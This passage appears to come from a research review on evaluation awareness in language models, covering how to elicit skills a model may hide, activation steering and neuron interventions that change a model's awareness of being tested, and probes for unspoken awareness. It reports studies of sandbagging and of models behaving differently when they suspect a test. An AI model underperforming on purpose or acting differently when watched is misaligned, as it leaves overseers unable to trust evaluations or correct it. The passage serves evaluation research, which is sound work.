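To elicit a skill the agent may be hiding, the evaluator can train a copy of the agent on a few worked examples and then give it new tasks. If success jumps from 5% to 60% after 20 examples, the agent probably had most of the skill already. The training could still have taught it something, so the evaluator should also train a comparable model known to lack the skill on the same examples. If training doesn't help, the examples may have been poor or too few, or the agent may still be underperforming on purpose.

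A score far below chance is another clue. An agent that gets 5% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. But Gemma's results on the reworded questions show that a misleading question might produce a similar pattern.

With all these methods, one reliable success under any condition shows that the agent has the skill, but no number of failures proves that the skill is missing. Failures are stronger evidence that it is missing when the agent also fails on harmless tasks, its scores don't change with the incentives, and training improves the agent no faster than it improves a model without the skill.

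### Changing awareness from inside the model

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can try to change the model's awareness of being tested without telling it anything. The usual method, *steering*, starts by comparing the model's activations on two sets of texts, such as reasoning that mentions a test and reasoning that doesn't. Shifting activations in the direction of the difference should make the model more aware that it is being tested, and shifting them the opposite way should make it less aware.

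Abdelnabi and Salem trained a classifier to recognise passages of reasoning in which a model suspected it was being tested, and the classifier was right 93% to 95% of the time. They then edited each model's weights to strengthen or weaken that pattern. The table shows how often the models voiced awareness on one set of prompts and carried out the 150 pairs of harmful requests.

| Model | Steering | Voiced awareness | Carried out: real names | Carried out: invented names |
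|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 17.7% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | Less aware | 0.8% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | More aware | 57.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 22.9% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| | Less aware | 6.2% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| | More aware | 44.7% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| | Less aware | 0.9% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| | More aware | 27.9% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

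Steering changed what all three models said about being tested in the intended direction, but its effects on behavior were inconsistent. Steering toward less awareness made QwQ carry out fewer harmful requests, but it doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out those with real names. Qwen3 also complied slightly more when steered toward more awareness. If steering changed only awareness of the test, we would expect the two directions to have opposite effects.

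The edit may instead affect refusal directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this by finding neurons that were unusually active or inactive while a model was writing about being tested. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average value for other text. The rate of voiced awareness, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across several models and benchmarks, fell to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect, and accuracy on general tests didn't change.

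Refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs where QwQ-32B never mentioned a test with or without the intervention. In those runs, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. They estimate that disturbing that part directly caused about half of the total fall in refusals, and that the loss of written remarks about tests caused 4% to 10%, or possibly none. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the role of awareness that the model didn't voice, because other internal changes may also have contributed.

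Like a leaky hint, steering therefore violates the exclusion restriction, so it is a poor instrument for estimating the effect of noticing a test.

The two studies also conflict on QwQ, which carried out fewer harmful requests when Abdelnabi and Salem reduced its awareness but refused fewer when Feng and colleagues did. The requests and methods differed, so both results may be right, but neither shows how QwQ would behave if it simply believed that it was in real use. Nayan and colleagues found an effect similar to Abdelnabi and Salem's in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering the model towards "deployment" lowered the success of harmful requests by 7.5 points and steering it towards "evaluation" raised it by the same amount, while random directions had no such effect.

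Strong steering can also break the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) that Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some settings. An evaluator who counted these as refusals would conclude that the model had become safer. Any study of this kind should therefore include ordinary harmless tasks.

### Can activations reveal unspoken awareness?

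Heidari and colleagues also compared what six open models represented internally with what they wrote. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real requests with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal score and the written signs never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models a random direction did just as well.

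This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because so few replies showed any sign of awareness. The model with the highest rate showed it in 6.1% of replies, and at that rate even a perfect internal score could reach a correlation of only about 0.41. At the lowest model's rate of 0.17%, the limit is about 0.07.

To test such methods properly, an evaluator needs to know when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that would reveal this by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. The researchers then trained Qwen to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

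When told in the prompt that it belonged to this family, the model used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU and 14.8% on WildChat. Adding a sentence that told the model it was being evaluated raised the rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%. A sentence telling it that it was not being evaluated brought the rate below 1% on every benchmark where it was tried. These swings suggest that the symbol tracks something about being tested, but also show how strongly a hint can change the thing it is meant to measure.

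The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before the symbol appeared. They used ten classifiers, 22 ways of translating activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and none worked reliably on all four. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results.

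The symbol may not be a perfect label either. It appeared mostly on questions laid out like exam items, and was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had suspected it was being tested. It also barely worked for agents. On AgentHarm, where models use tools over several steps, the model added the symbol in only 6.3% of runs even when told it was being evaluated.
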